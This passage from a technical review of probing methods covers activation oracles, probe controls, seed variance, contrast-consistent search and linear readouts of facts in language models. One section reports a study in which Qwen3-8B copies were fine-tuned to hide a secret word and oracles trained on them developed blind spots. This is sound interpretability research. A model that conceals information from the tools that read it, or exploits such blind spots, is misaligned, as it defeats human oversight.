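Moving a cutoff can change a NO to a YES for "Volvo Buses made the B58", but it can't make a model answer an open question with "Volvo Buses" if the model gives that name almost no probability. The surface features should matter less, because the wrong name of a chief executive is usually as complete as the right one. But other cues, such as how famous a candidate is, could take their place, so factual probes still need a baseline that uses only the text.

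### How confident an oracle should be

An oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to its errors, and agreement between repeated answers is a better one. Torrielli and colleagues compared these with other sources of confidence on the secret-word task, using 6,000 samples for each of four oracles. AUC here measures how well each source separates correct answers from incorrect ones:

| Source of confidence | AUC across four oracles |
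|---|---|
| A number that the oracle writes | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.64–0.81 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 |
| Scores for the 20 possible words | 0.92–0.96 |

The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave its confidence as "100" almost every time, although only 21.7% of its answers were correct, so its average calibration error was about 78 points. But the probability it assigned to "very high", one of five labels, contained some information. As with the YES/NO margin, the output scores were more useful than the answer the model wrote.

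Without a list of possible words, agreement among samples was the most reliable measure. It tended to be too high or too low, depending on the oracle and on how random the sampling was, but five secret words with known answers were enough to correct most of this error. With a list, scoring the candidates worked even better. For every oracle, at least 90% of the most confident half of these choices were correct.

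Good calibration doesn't show whether an answer came from the activations, though. An oracle can be both confident and correct when it draws a fact, such as the name of Microsoft's chief executive, from its own weights. In the secret-word task, confidence is also evidence about the source, because a reliably correct answer has to come from the activations.

### Words that an oracle learns not to report

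Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles read a model worse after training on that model's activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and trained a separate oracle on activations from each copy. On copies that would give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same one.

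The blind spot was specific to the word. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the moon oracle did the reverse. Each oracle probably learned to ignore its secret word because the word left a trace in nearly all of the oracle's training activations but was hardly ever the right answer to a training question.

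The information seems to have reached the oracle anyway. Linear probes on the oracle's own late-layer activations identified the secret word about 93% of the time when the target was giving hints, where chance is 20%. Removing the fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 of the oracle partly restored its ability to name the word. This suggests that the blind spot arises as the oracle turns this information into an answer.

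Probes on the target models' activations were more than 98% accurate, even when the models were answering unrelated questions such as "What is 15 times 27?" But activations from the same fine-tuned copies appeared in both the training and the test data. A probe could therefore identify a copy by some quirk of its training and return the word that went with it, without reading the word itself. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this weakness for the target models, and the probes inside the oracles have it too.

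The remedy is to test each probe on copies it wasn't trained on. Bersia and Gaintseva did something similar. They trained probes on one type of fine-tuning, tested them on the others, and report that the probes transferred well. The original oracle's 94% is also independent evidence that the secret was readable, since that oracle was never trained on any of the copies.

One condition also guarded against text inversion by giving every copy the same request for a hint and the same fixed reply, such as "I understand." Because the words were identical, only the models' internal states could reveal the secret. The original oracle still did well on the copies that normally gave hints.

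### Controls for claims about the target

To show that a decoder's answer about Microsoft's chief executive reflects the target model's knowledge, researchers first need to check what the decoder outputs with no activation. If it still outputs "Satya Nadella", perhaps because Nadella is so well known, the answer is no evidence that the decoder read the activation. Researchers can then shuffle the activations to test whether the decoder responds to its input. Given an activation from "Toyota", it should name the head of Toyota. But a decoder that uses the activation only to identify the company would pass both tests, so researchers also need to compare it with a decoder that receives the company's name as text.

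A different decoder can help test whether a reading comes from the target's activations, provided it can decode them but cannot produce the fact on its own. If it still outputs the right person's name, the name probably came from the target. If it fails, researchers should check whether it can at least identify the company, which Ministral apparently could not do from Llama's activations.

The most direct control is to teach the target model a fact that no other model knows, such as the head of an invented company, and to run the same readout on an untaught copy. The success rate on the untaught copy shows how often the readout succeeds by guessing, and any higher rate on the taught copy must come from what the model learned. This works for probes too, as long as no company appears in both the training and the test data. Probes also need a control with shuffled labels and a baseline that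 uses only the text.

A probe that judges whether statements are true should be compared with the model's own logit margin, using a cutoff fitted on the probe's training examples. Only a probe that outperforms this baseline gives a reason to think that the activations contain information that the output scores don't. Fine-tuning the model on the same labels would show how much of the probe's remaining advantage comes from training on them.

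## What differences between probe training runs mean

Training a probe twice can produce two different probes. If ten runs on the same musicians gave ten different results, that alone wouldn't show that the model is unsure who plays what, or that its activations don't contain the fact. We would first need to know what changed between the runs and what differed in the results.

Runs can differ in the probe's direction, in its predictions for individual statements and in its overall accuracy. Two probes can point in different directions and still agree on every statement, and two probes with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. The causes vary as well:

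| What changes between runs | What this affects |
|---|---|
| Random seed | The starting weights or the order of the training examples |
| Training sample | Which probe fits best |
| Train–test split | The training examples and the test questions at once |
| Layer | The activation itself, which may hold different information |
| Numerical precision | Rounding, and sometimes the text that the model generates |
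| Underlying model | Everything, including what each entry of the activation stands for |

Only a change of seed keeps the activations, labels and test questions the same. The spread in the Patchscopes comparison on GPT-J, for instance, is across layers, so it doesn't measure variation between repeated training runs. Differences between truth directions fitted to different tasks come from different data. Comparing directions between models makes little sense, because two models could store the same facts with the entries of their activations in a different order.

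### When the seed should have no effect

Researchers often fit probes by logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. Training then minimises

average loss on the training examples + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This function has a single minimum. Suppose two different weight vectors were tied for the lowest value. Halfway between them, the average loss would be no higher than theirs, because the loss is convex, and the penalty would be strictly lower. The halfway point would beat both, so there can't be a tie. With fixed data and a fixed λ, a seed can therefore change the result only if training stops before it reaches the minimum.

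A probe may look fully trained while its scores on new statements still depend on the random seed. Each gradient step on the loss adds multiples of the training activations to w, so with 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions, these steps leave the random starting weights unchanged in at least 3,996 dimensions. Only the penalty shrinks that part, by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, 37% of it remains after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. What remains doesn't affect the training scores, so the problem is easy to miss. Starting from zero avoids it, as does difference of means, which doesn't use a seed.

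Probes with a hidden layer have a nonconvex loss, so separate runs can reach different solutions even after thorough training. Some of these differences are superficial. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their weights changes the probe's parameters but not its outputs, so comparing these probes' predictions is more informative than comparing their weights.

### A hundred points in 4,096 dimensions

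Suppose we have 100 labelled activations with 4,096 entries each, and no activation is a weighted sum of the others. We want a weight vector w that gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1. This gives 100 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which leaves 3,996 unknowns free. The equations have a solution for any labels, even ones assigned by coin flips, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the activations encode truth.

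The solutions can also look very different from one another. Let w\* be the shortest one, and let u be any vector perpendicular to all 100 activations. Adding u to w\* changes none of the training scores. Take two such additions that are perpendicular to each other and k times as long as w\*. The two resulting probes have a cosine of

1 / (1 + k²)

which is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.1 for k = 3. The L2 penalty removes this freedom because u adds length without reducing the loss. But a different set of 100 statements would give a different w\*.

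In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) measured how much a probe depends on its training sample. They trained ten L2-regularised logistic probes to detect whether a small Gemma model was writing a toxic reply, each on a separate set of 500 examples. The average cosine between two probes was 0.25, and the range was about 0.17 to 0.33. Two random directions in a thousand-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the probes were more similar than chance, but only weakly similar.

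Wehner and Fritz suggest three causes: differences between the samples, the many directions that work in high dimensions, and convergence to different local minima. The third can't be right, since the training loss for each of these probes has only one minimum. Differences between the samples could account for the whole result. If each probe is the sum of a direction that all ten share and an unrelated part that comes from its own sample, a cosine of 0.25 between two probes means that the unrelated part is √3 times as long as the shared one. Each probe would then have a cosine of 0.5 with the shared direction, and the average of all ten would have a cosine of 0.88 with it.

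The probes worked despite their differences. Two separate groups of them had AUCs of 0.974 and 0.957 on a version of the model that Wehner and Fritz had fine-tuned without probes. Information can therefore be easy to read even when the probes' directions have low similarity.

### Small tests and misleading averages

Accuracy varies for a more mundane reason too. If a probe is right half the time and we test it on 40 questions, the standard error of its accuracy is

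√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079

or about 8 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such tests would give a result between 35% and 65%, so one probe at 45% and another at 58% may be equally useless. More seeds don't help if every run faces the same 40 questions. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 2,500 questions.

An average over training runs can hide how their results are distributed. If five runs reach an accuracy of 0.95 and five reach 0.55, their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.20. A reader who sees only "0.75 ± 0.20" would probably imagine a mediocre and somewhat unstable probe, although no run scored near 0.75. It is more useful to investigate what the probes from the five good runs detect that the others do not.

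In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes on activations from models' written reasoning, some to predict the model's final answer and others to predict the next option it would mention. For one layer of a Qwen model, they subtracted the final-answer probe's gain over its baseline from the next-option probe's gain over its own. Three training runs with different seeds gave differences of +0.345, −0.318 and −0.352. The average is −0.108, with an interval from −0.161 to −0.056 that contains none of the three values. In the run with the positive value, the final-answer probe had failed to improve on its validation data. Han and colleagues warn against interpreting the average on its own.

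### Several features that fit equally well

Sometimes runs differ because they have learned different things. The clearest examples come from contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and save the activation for each.
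2. Normalise the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that outputs a probability for each text, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01. The loss is the same for a probe and its exact opposite, so researchers use labels to decide which end means "true". Two seeds that produce probe directions with a cosine of −1 have therefore found the same axis.

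Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a rule based on any yes-or-no property of a question can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss, even if the property is unrelated to truth. For example, a rule could assign 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question. A linear probe can learn such a rule only if the exclusive-or of the property and the last word ("Yes" or "No") is linearly readable from the activations, so the proof doesn't show which properties CCS will find in practice.

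Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using 50 seeds per experiment. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews, the probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to chance. Many of the probes, but not all, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

In another experiment, the model had to identify the topic of a text after seeing examples answered by a character called Alice. Alice was always right except about companies. The prompt explained that she gives wrong answers about them because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, although the runs differed only in their random starting weights. On other topics, the probes did relatively well. The probes had split between two features,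 the text's actual topic and Alice's answer, so someone who saw only their average accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the model had a poor grasp of which texts were about companies.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove success either. When each prompt stated Alice's opinion of a film review outright, the split disappeared and the probes consistently tracked her opinion instead of the review. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes may be detecting whether the word for her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than representing her beliefs.

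#### Removing the randomness

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, looked at how the effect of the seed depends on the data. They trained CCS probes on nine datasets, using activations from the middle of Llama-2-7B and 30 seeds. Here are the mean accuracies and standard deviations for five of the datasets, in per cent, at the token that gives the answer and at the full stop after it:

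| Dataset | Answer | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| Plausible causes and effects (COPA) | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |

For film reviews, moving the probe one token to the right left the mean unchanged but raised the spread from 0 to 7 points. The spread therefore depends on more than the model's knowledge. The COPA result at the full stop has little spread because nearly every run was close to chance.

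Schouten and Bloem replace the training in CCS with a direct calculation. If a statement and its negation have opposite values along a direction, those values cancel when we add the two activations. Along a good direction, these sums therefore vary little compared with the activations themselves. Finding that direction is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution, so the method needs no starting weights. It was about as accurate as CCS.

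The eigenvalues also show how many directions meet this condition. On the datasets where CCS was unreliable, the pairs of texts did not isolate a single feature, which supports the idea that different seeds led CCS to different features. A deterministic method isn't automatically safer, because it returns the same direction every time even if another feature fits the data almost as well. Only someone who inspects the eigenvalues will notice the other feature.

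### Many directions for one fact

Probes with different directions can also read the same information. Farquhar and colleagues cite experiments by Roger, who trained a series of CCS probes for the same questions, requiring each new probe's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, average accuracy had dropped only slightly. In UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, excluding the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. So there were at least 20 perpendicular candidates for a truth direction.

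When Roger repeated ordinary CCS with ten seeds on one dataset, the directions were fairly similar wherever the probes were accurate, with cosines of around 0.4 or more. Untrained probes with random weights were also surprisingly accurate once labels were used to decide which end of the direction meant "true", so good accuracy alone is weak evidence that a direction is special.

Roger then removed one direction from the activations, the difference between the average true and average false activation. Both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy. Roger concluded that the data had no intrinsic redundancy, since a single direction held everything a linear probe could use.

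A commenter disagreed with this conclusion. Imagine that every entry of the activation is a copy of the same number plus a little noise. Each entry is then a good probe by itself, and all of these probes are perpendicular. But the average of the entries contains nearly all the information, and subtracting it from every entry removes that information. Such data are clearly redundant, even though removing one direction is enough to defeat every linear probe. Roger accepted that the definition of redundancy had been ungenerous and offered a simpler case. In four dimensions, it looks like this:

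| | Activation | After removing the first entry | After removing the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| False statements | (−1, −1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

Suppose an activation vector has four entries, each of which perfectly separates true statements from false ones. Four probes that each read a different entry would have cosines of zero with one another, yet they would agree on every statement. Finding twenty perpendicular probes therefore doesn't imply that the model contains twenty different notions of truth.

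Comparing predictions can help distinguish redundancy from a choice between features. Two yes-or-no probes with accuracies a₁ and a₂ and unrelated errors should agree on a share of

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

of the questions, which is 82% if both are 90% accurate. Higher agreement means that they tend to make the same mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues made this comparison between CCS and principal component analysis, which looks for the direction of greatest variation and ignores consistency. The two methods agreed more than unrelated methods would in every case. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) compares probes by cosine but recommends measuring agreement in future work.

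### Rounding errors and changed text

Even after training, a probe can classify the same statement differently from one run to the next, because the activations it receives depend slightly on how the computer runs the model. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Processing more prompts at once can change the order of additions inside a model.

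Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam in three models, then applied each one, without retraining, to activations that the model had computed with other batch sizes or number formats. For probes that read the end of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and 0.076% of individual classifications changed.

The changes were larger when the model generated text first. At the twentieth generated token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on average. The movement in accuracy was about nine times smaller because verdicts flipped both ways, with 6,671 changing in one direction and 6,813 in the other.

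Most of these flips came from differences in the generated text rather than from rounding in the activation that the probe read. Where both runs had generated the same tokens, only 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% where the tokens differed. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the text that follows then differs too. So if the verdicts on a generated answer differ between two runs, we should first check whether both runs generated the same answer.

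Khatri used only one training seed, so we can't tell whether retraining the probes would produce a difference larger or smaller than 0.47 points. The tasks were also easier than most factual questions, and probes whose scores lie closer to the cutoff would probably have classifications that flip more often.

### Choosing the best of 100 seeds

Training many probes and keeping the best one is risky when the test is small. Suppose we train 100 probes that guess independently and choose the one with the highest accuracy on 40 questions. That probe will typically score about 70% on those questions and 50% on any others.

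In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem when training Google's Gemini probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. For each probe design, they trained probes with 100 random seeds, kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data and reported its loss on separate test data.

Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss, rather than the median seed, reduced the test loss by only 0.008 on average across designs, and by 0.003 for the median design. Changing the design made a far bigger difference, with a test loss of 0.064 for a simple linear probe and 0.025 for the best design. Validation loss was an imperfect guide, since for many designs another seed would have done much better on the test data. Most of these designs are nonlinear and none reads facts, so these effects may differ in size for factual probes.

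The study's error bars measure different kinds of uncertainty for probes and language models. For a probe, Kramár and colleagues fit a smooth distribution to the validation and test losses of its 100 runs. They draw 100 artificial runs from this distribution, select the one with the lowest validation loss and record its test loss. Repeating this 20,000 times gives a 95% interval for the test loss they would get if they trained and selected a probe again. A language model that classifies the same requests has only one deterministic run, so its interval reflects the limited number of test examples.

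The probes' intervals leave out the uncertainty from the test examples, so two intervals in the same chart can reflect different sources of uncertainty. Han and colleagues resample the questions to compute their intervals but leave out variation between seeds. A complete interval includes both sources. If they are independent, their variances add, so standard errors of 3 points from the seeds and 4 from the questions combine to 5 points.

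### When every run fails

If an activation contains nothing about a fact, every probe should perform at chance on new questions. But chance performance doesn't prove that the information is absent, because probes can also fail for other reasons.

Han and colleagues encountered this problem with a set of artificial reasoning problems. They trained probes on activations from throughout a model's reasoning to predict which candidate answer it would mention next. For a Qwen model with four billion parameters, only 2 of 12 probes lowered their loss on the training data. For one with eight billion, the final training loss was between 1.80 and 1.91, above the 1.79 or so that guessing evenly among the candidates would give. They reported no accuracies, because a probe that hasn't learned its training data can't show what the activations lack.

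The information was available in a related setting. When the four-billion-parameter model reasoned in ordinary text, a simpler probe reading the activation just before a mention identified the next candidate with 96.6% accuracy.

Planting a known signal is one way to check whether a probe could have succeeded. On the same type of problem, Han and colleagues found that the final answer was barely readable just before the model mentioned a different candidate. They then added the right answer's embedding to each activation, at several strengths, and trained the probe again:

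| Planted signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| About one thirtieth of full strength | 24.9% |
| One tenth | 31.7% |
| Full strength | 97.5% |

The chance level was 18.6%. The probe would therefore have detected the answer if the model had encoded it in this form at a tenth of full strength. It might still have missed an answer encoded along another direction or in a nonlinear form.

Larger probes also failed to recover the answer in a separate test on activations from before the reasoning began. As Han and colleagues increased the probe's size, training accuracy rose from 30% to 96%, but accuracy on new problems stayed between 16% and 19%, which means the larger probes were memorising their examples. Checking that training loss falls is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

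A successful training run is much more informative than a failed one. A probe that guessed at random would get at least 38 of 40 new yes-or-no questions right less than once in a billion attempts. If one run out of ten reaches that accuracy, the other nine are no reason to think that the information is missing. The successful run still needs the usual controls for shortcuts.

### Uncertainty about the probe and uncertainty in the model

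The spread between probe runs doesn't measure the model's own uncertainty. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that Davis played a certain concert, and its activation encodes that number along one direction. Ten well-trained probes could all return 0.6. Conversely, if the model is certain but we have only 20 training examples, ten probes trained on different examples may disagree widely.

The standard way to estimate a model's confidence, according to *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), is to train a probe to predict whether the model's answer is correct and use the predicted probability. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) fits linear models that predict each layer's activations from the previous layer's, then combines their results to predict whether the answer is correct. Some versions keep a distribution over the linear models' weights, but versions without one also did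 significantly better than the model's highest output probability. A useful estimate of the model's confidence evidently doesn't require measuring the probe's own uncertainty.

The probe's own uncertainty also matters, and we can estimate it without relying on seeds. We can train many probes on random resamples of the training examples, drawn with replacement, and see how much their predictions differ. Or we can calculate a distribution over all the linear probes that could explain the data, as Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023) do in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*.

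The method starts with a broad distribution over linear functions of the activation. Each labelled example shifts the distribution towards functions that fit it, and a formula gives the updated distribution directly. For a new activation, the method returns a range of plausible probabilities, which is narrow near the training examples and widens further away.

This method distinguishes two situations in which an ordinary probe gives the same output. If 50 of 100 nearly identical activations are labeled "true" and 50 are labeled "false", the probe should output 0.5 with low uncertainty. For an activation unlike anything in the training data, it should also output 0.5, but with high uncertainty, because the data provide no evidence either way. In a simplified version of the method that counts each label once, the standard deviation of the probability is about 0.05 in the first situation and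 0.46 in the second.

Wang and colleagues compared their Gaussian process probe with an ensemble of 100 logistic regressions trained on resampled data. They used images of coloured shapes and flipped some of the labels at random. When half of the labels for a concept were wrong, the ensemble gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 after as few as eight examples, while the Gaussian process probe stayed near 0.5. The ensemble was probably overconfident because each regression can perfectly separate a few examples in a high-dimensional space, even when their labels are random.

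Wang and colleagues describe the ambiguity that remains after many examples as how fuzzy a concept is to the model, but in this test they created the ambiguity by changing labels, without changing the model. Their terms therefore need some caution when applied to facts. They also tested the method only on image models, so its value for factual probes in language models is still unknown.

### What each pattern allows us to conclude

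| Observed pattern | Permitted inference | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| L2-regularised logistic probes differ between seeds on the same data | Training stopped too early | Train for longer, or start from zero |
| Directions differ between training samples | The examples don't pin down the direction | Add examples and see whether the cosines rise |
| Directions differ but predictions agree | Several directions read much the same information | Average the probes, or remove the difference of means and retrain |
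| Accuracy differs by a few points on a small test | None, if the gap is within the standard error | Use more questions and count the predictions that change |
| Accuracies fall into two groups | The runs found different solutions | Check training losses, then compare each group's predictions with other features, such as a character's opinion |
| All runs agree and score well | The probes read something that goes with the labels | Test on cases where truth and the likely shortcuts diverge |
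| All runs are near chance | This kind of probe did not find the fact here | Check the training loss, plant a signal, and try other layers and readouts |
| One run does very well on new questions and the rest fail | The activations probably contain usable information | Repeat that run on fresh questions with shuffled-label controls |
| Verdicts change with batch size or precision | Rounding changed the activations or the generated text | Compare only cases with identical text |
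| Runs disagree about one statement | The probe's verdict on it is unreliable | Compare the disagreement with the model's own output probabilities |

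## What would let probes match generative decoding

Most comparisons so far have given one method an advantage. For example, a classifier can't return a name that is missing from its labels, and a Patchscope that tries every layer has many chances to be right. To find out whether a probe can match generation, we need to compare two methods that differ only in how they read the activation.

### What counts as a match

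The requirements depend on the reading task:

| Task | What both methods receive | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying | The same statements, and labelled examples for setting a cutoff | The right verdict |
| Selecting | The same question and candidates | The right candidate in first place |
| Producing | The subject and relation, with no candidates | The complete answer, even if it never occurred in training |

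In all three tasks, the test questions should be about subjects that neither method was trained on. In the producing task, the answers should also be absent from training.

Both methods should learn from the same labelled examples. If a probe trains on 1,000 questions with answers, we should fine-tune the model or decoder on them too, since Liu and colleagues found that this can change which method is more accurate. We should also compare how much compute each method uses for training and for each reading, including any separate model runs for the candidate answers.

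The choice of facts also affects the result. Several studies kept only facts that the model had answered correctly, which guarantees ordinary generation a score of 100%. Keeping only the facts it got wrong would guarantee a score of 0%. A fairer rule is to include every fact that appeared in a known set of training texts, whether or not the model can answer questions about it.

### Predicting output vectors instead of labels

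Vector readouts such as LREs don't need a fixed list of labels, but Hernandez and colleagues estimated each LRE from only eight examples. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues used hundreds of examples for many relations and proposed a theory of why a linear map might work.

The theory is about a one-layer transformer that memorises facts about N subjects and R relations. In the proof, a subject's embedding is a stack of blocks, one for each relation, and each block contains a code for the answer:

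Miles Davis = (code for trumpet, code for Alton, …)

A small MLP receives this vector together with the relation and passes on only the matching block. Each code has 6 log₂ N entries, and one further entry holds the number of the relation, so the embedding has

6R log₂ N + 1

entries. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, that is 1,153.

If a model stores facts this way, a linear readout for instruments only has to copy the first block. It will work for any subject, even one whose instrument no training subject plays. Fitting this readout takes about as many independent training subjects as the embedding has entries, which would leave more than 2,900 of the 4,096 subjects for testing.

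Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on random facts and found a similar structure. For each relation, they fitted a linear map on some subjects and tested it on the others. When the embeddings were large enough for the model to memorise the facts, the maps recovered the answers almost perfectly. No two subjects shared an answer within a relation, so none of the test answers had appeared in the map's training data. This is good evidence that a linear readout can produce answers outside its training set, at least in a very simple model.

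Two models with perfect recall can give opposite probing results, depending on where they store their facts. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained models whose subject embeddings stayed at their random starting values. These models memorised 16 relations with perfect accuracy, but needed embeddings of 512 entries instead of 128. Linear readouts from their subject embeddings stayed at chance because the facts were in the later weights.

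#### From random facts to real ones

Ravfogel and colleagues then tested five language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 42 relations. For each relation and layer, they trained a probe to turn the subject's activation directly into the output vector of the answer's first token, which is that token's row in the model's output matrix. They trained on four fifths of the subjects, tested on the rest, and ranked every token in the vocabulary by its similarity to the probe's output.

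Their main measure, mean reciprocal rank (MRR), is the average of 1 divided by the correct token's rank. Ranks of 1, 2 and 4, for example, give (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 0.58. These are averages over the five models:

| Category | MRR before the first layer | MRR at the best layer | Top token correct at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 | 63% |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 | 52% |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 | 47% |
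| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 | 48% |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 | 38% |

A person's name alone reveals a good deal about their gender, language and country, which probably explains much of the score of 0.44 before the first layer. The layers add only the rise from 0.44 to 0.69. Reporting the layer that scores best on the test subjects also biases the scores slightly upward.

The training and test sets had different subjects but could share answers. Many answers recur, such as a person's religion or a film's genre, so the probe could have acted much like a classifier and returned only tokens close to its training targets. Ravfogel and colleagues had also collected the names of people's parents and spouses, but left these out of their final set of seven relations for people. Films scored lowest, and several of their relations, including director, producer and screenwriter, have personal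 names as answers. This fits the suspicion that answers absent from the training data are harder for the probe, but confirming it would require scoring those answers separately.

Because a language model had compiled the dataset, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on T-REx, which links Wikipedia text to facts in the database Wikidata. They kept only facts for which the answer's first token was among the model's top three predictions. In three models, the probes' top token was correct for 53% to 55% of these facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. In the two Llama models, accuracy was about 85% for the languages a person speaks but 30% to 35% for place of birth.

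That baseline rules out a probe that always gives the same answer, but not one that chooses among several common answers. A classifier trained on the same examples would be a better comparison. The largest category also has only 1,662 subjects, too few to determine the maps fully in the larger models.

#### Names longer than one token

These probes, like LREs, predict only the first token of an answer. Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) handle complete names in *Cosine Similarity as Logits?* with DEER, a method that computes a vector for each candidate name. They give the model the name and a short description, ask for its meaning in one word, and save the last activation before the reply. They compute a vector for the question in a similar way, using a prompt with eight solved examples and an unfinished fact. The predicted answer is the candidate whose vector has the highest cosine similarity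 to the question's vector.

DEER's main advantage over BEAR, an older method, is speed. BEAR runs the model on every combination of question and candidate, which would mean 3.8 billion inputs for the 93,003 questions and 40,943 candidates in one test. DEER processes each question and each candidate once, so it needs only about 134,000. With a small GPT-2 model, DEER took 16 minutes, and Jinno and colleagues estimate that BEAR would have taken 330 days. BEAR also tended to rank long names lower, while DEER's rankings showed no correlation with length.

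DEER's top answer can be right much less often than the one the model's own output scores rank first. In a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, DEER ranked the right answer first for 9% of questions, while applying the model's output matrix to the same question vector did so for 22%, as Jinno and colleagues found. The two methods placed the right answer in the top ten about equally often (35% and 36%). The comparison used only single-token answers because the output matrix can't score longer names directly, so it doesn't show how DEER compares with generation on longer names, where DEER would be most useful.

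DEER also differs from a probe on the subject's activation because its question vector comes from the point where the model is about to answer, after every layer has processed both the subject and the relation. It needs no trained weights, so candidates can be new, but someone still has to list them. The candidates' descriptions could also reveal answers, for example by describing one as the founder of a particular company.

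### Changing the training text

Another approach is to train the model so that its facts are easier to read. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested how the wording of the training text affects this. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, and trained small models on their biographies. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half:

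| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, random orders | 96.6% |

The models trained on a single biography had memorised the text almost perfectly, but they had linked later facts to earlier ones rather than to the person's name. If the employer always comes fifth, a model can predict it from the birth date, city, university and field of study that it has just read. A question that gives only the person's name provides none of these. When the order varies, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model then has only the name to predict it from.

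Probes showed the same difference. With one biography per person, a probe near the start of the text identified the employer about 2% of the time, and accuracy stayed low until just before the employer's name. With varied biographies, accuracy was close to 100% before the text had mentioned any of the six facts. In a second test, where the input was only the person's name, the probes' accuracy closely matched that of the fine-tuned models' answers.

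Allen-Zhu and Li call their probes "nearly linear" because they also trained a small change to the model's input embeddings. That change adds about 100,000 weights in the first test and roughly eight times as many in the second, and its effects pass through all the model's nonlinear layers. A strictly linear probe might do worse. The answers also came from short lists, such as 263 employers, so the probes were tested on new people whose answers had already appeared in training.

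Varied text can remove a reason for both probes and generation to fail, but it helps both equally, so it doesn't give probes an advantage. Rewriting every fact may not be necessary. When Allen-Zhu and Li added varied biographies of another 100,000 people, accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

Tokenisation may matter too. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on sentences about real people, companies and other subjects, and a linear readout from its input embeddings found the right first token for 71% of held-out facts. In a similar experiment that gave every name a single token, the figure was over 97%. But giving every person their own token isn't practical.

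#### Readable facts and later learning

Evidence from existing models also links how linearly readable a model's facts are to what the model can do with them. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, replaced the answers of known relations with arbitrary words, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on the new answers for Paris ("crab") and other places, without explaining the rule, and then asked about Munich. The model can answer correctly only by using information it already stores about Munich.

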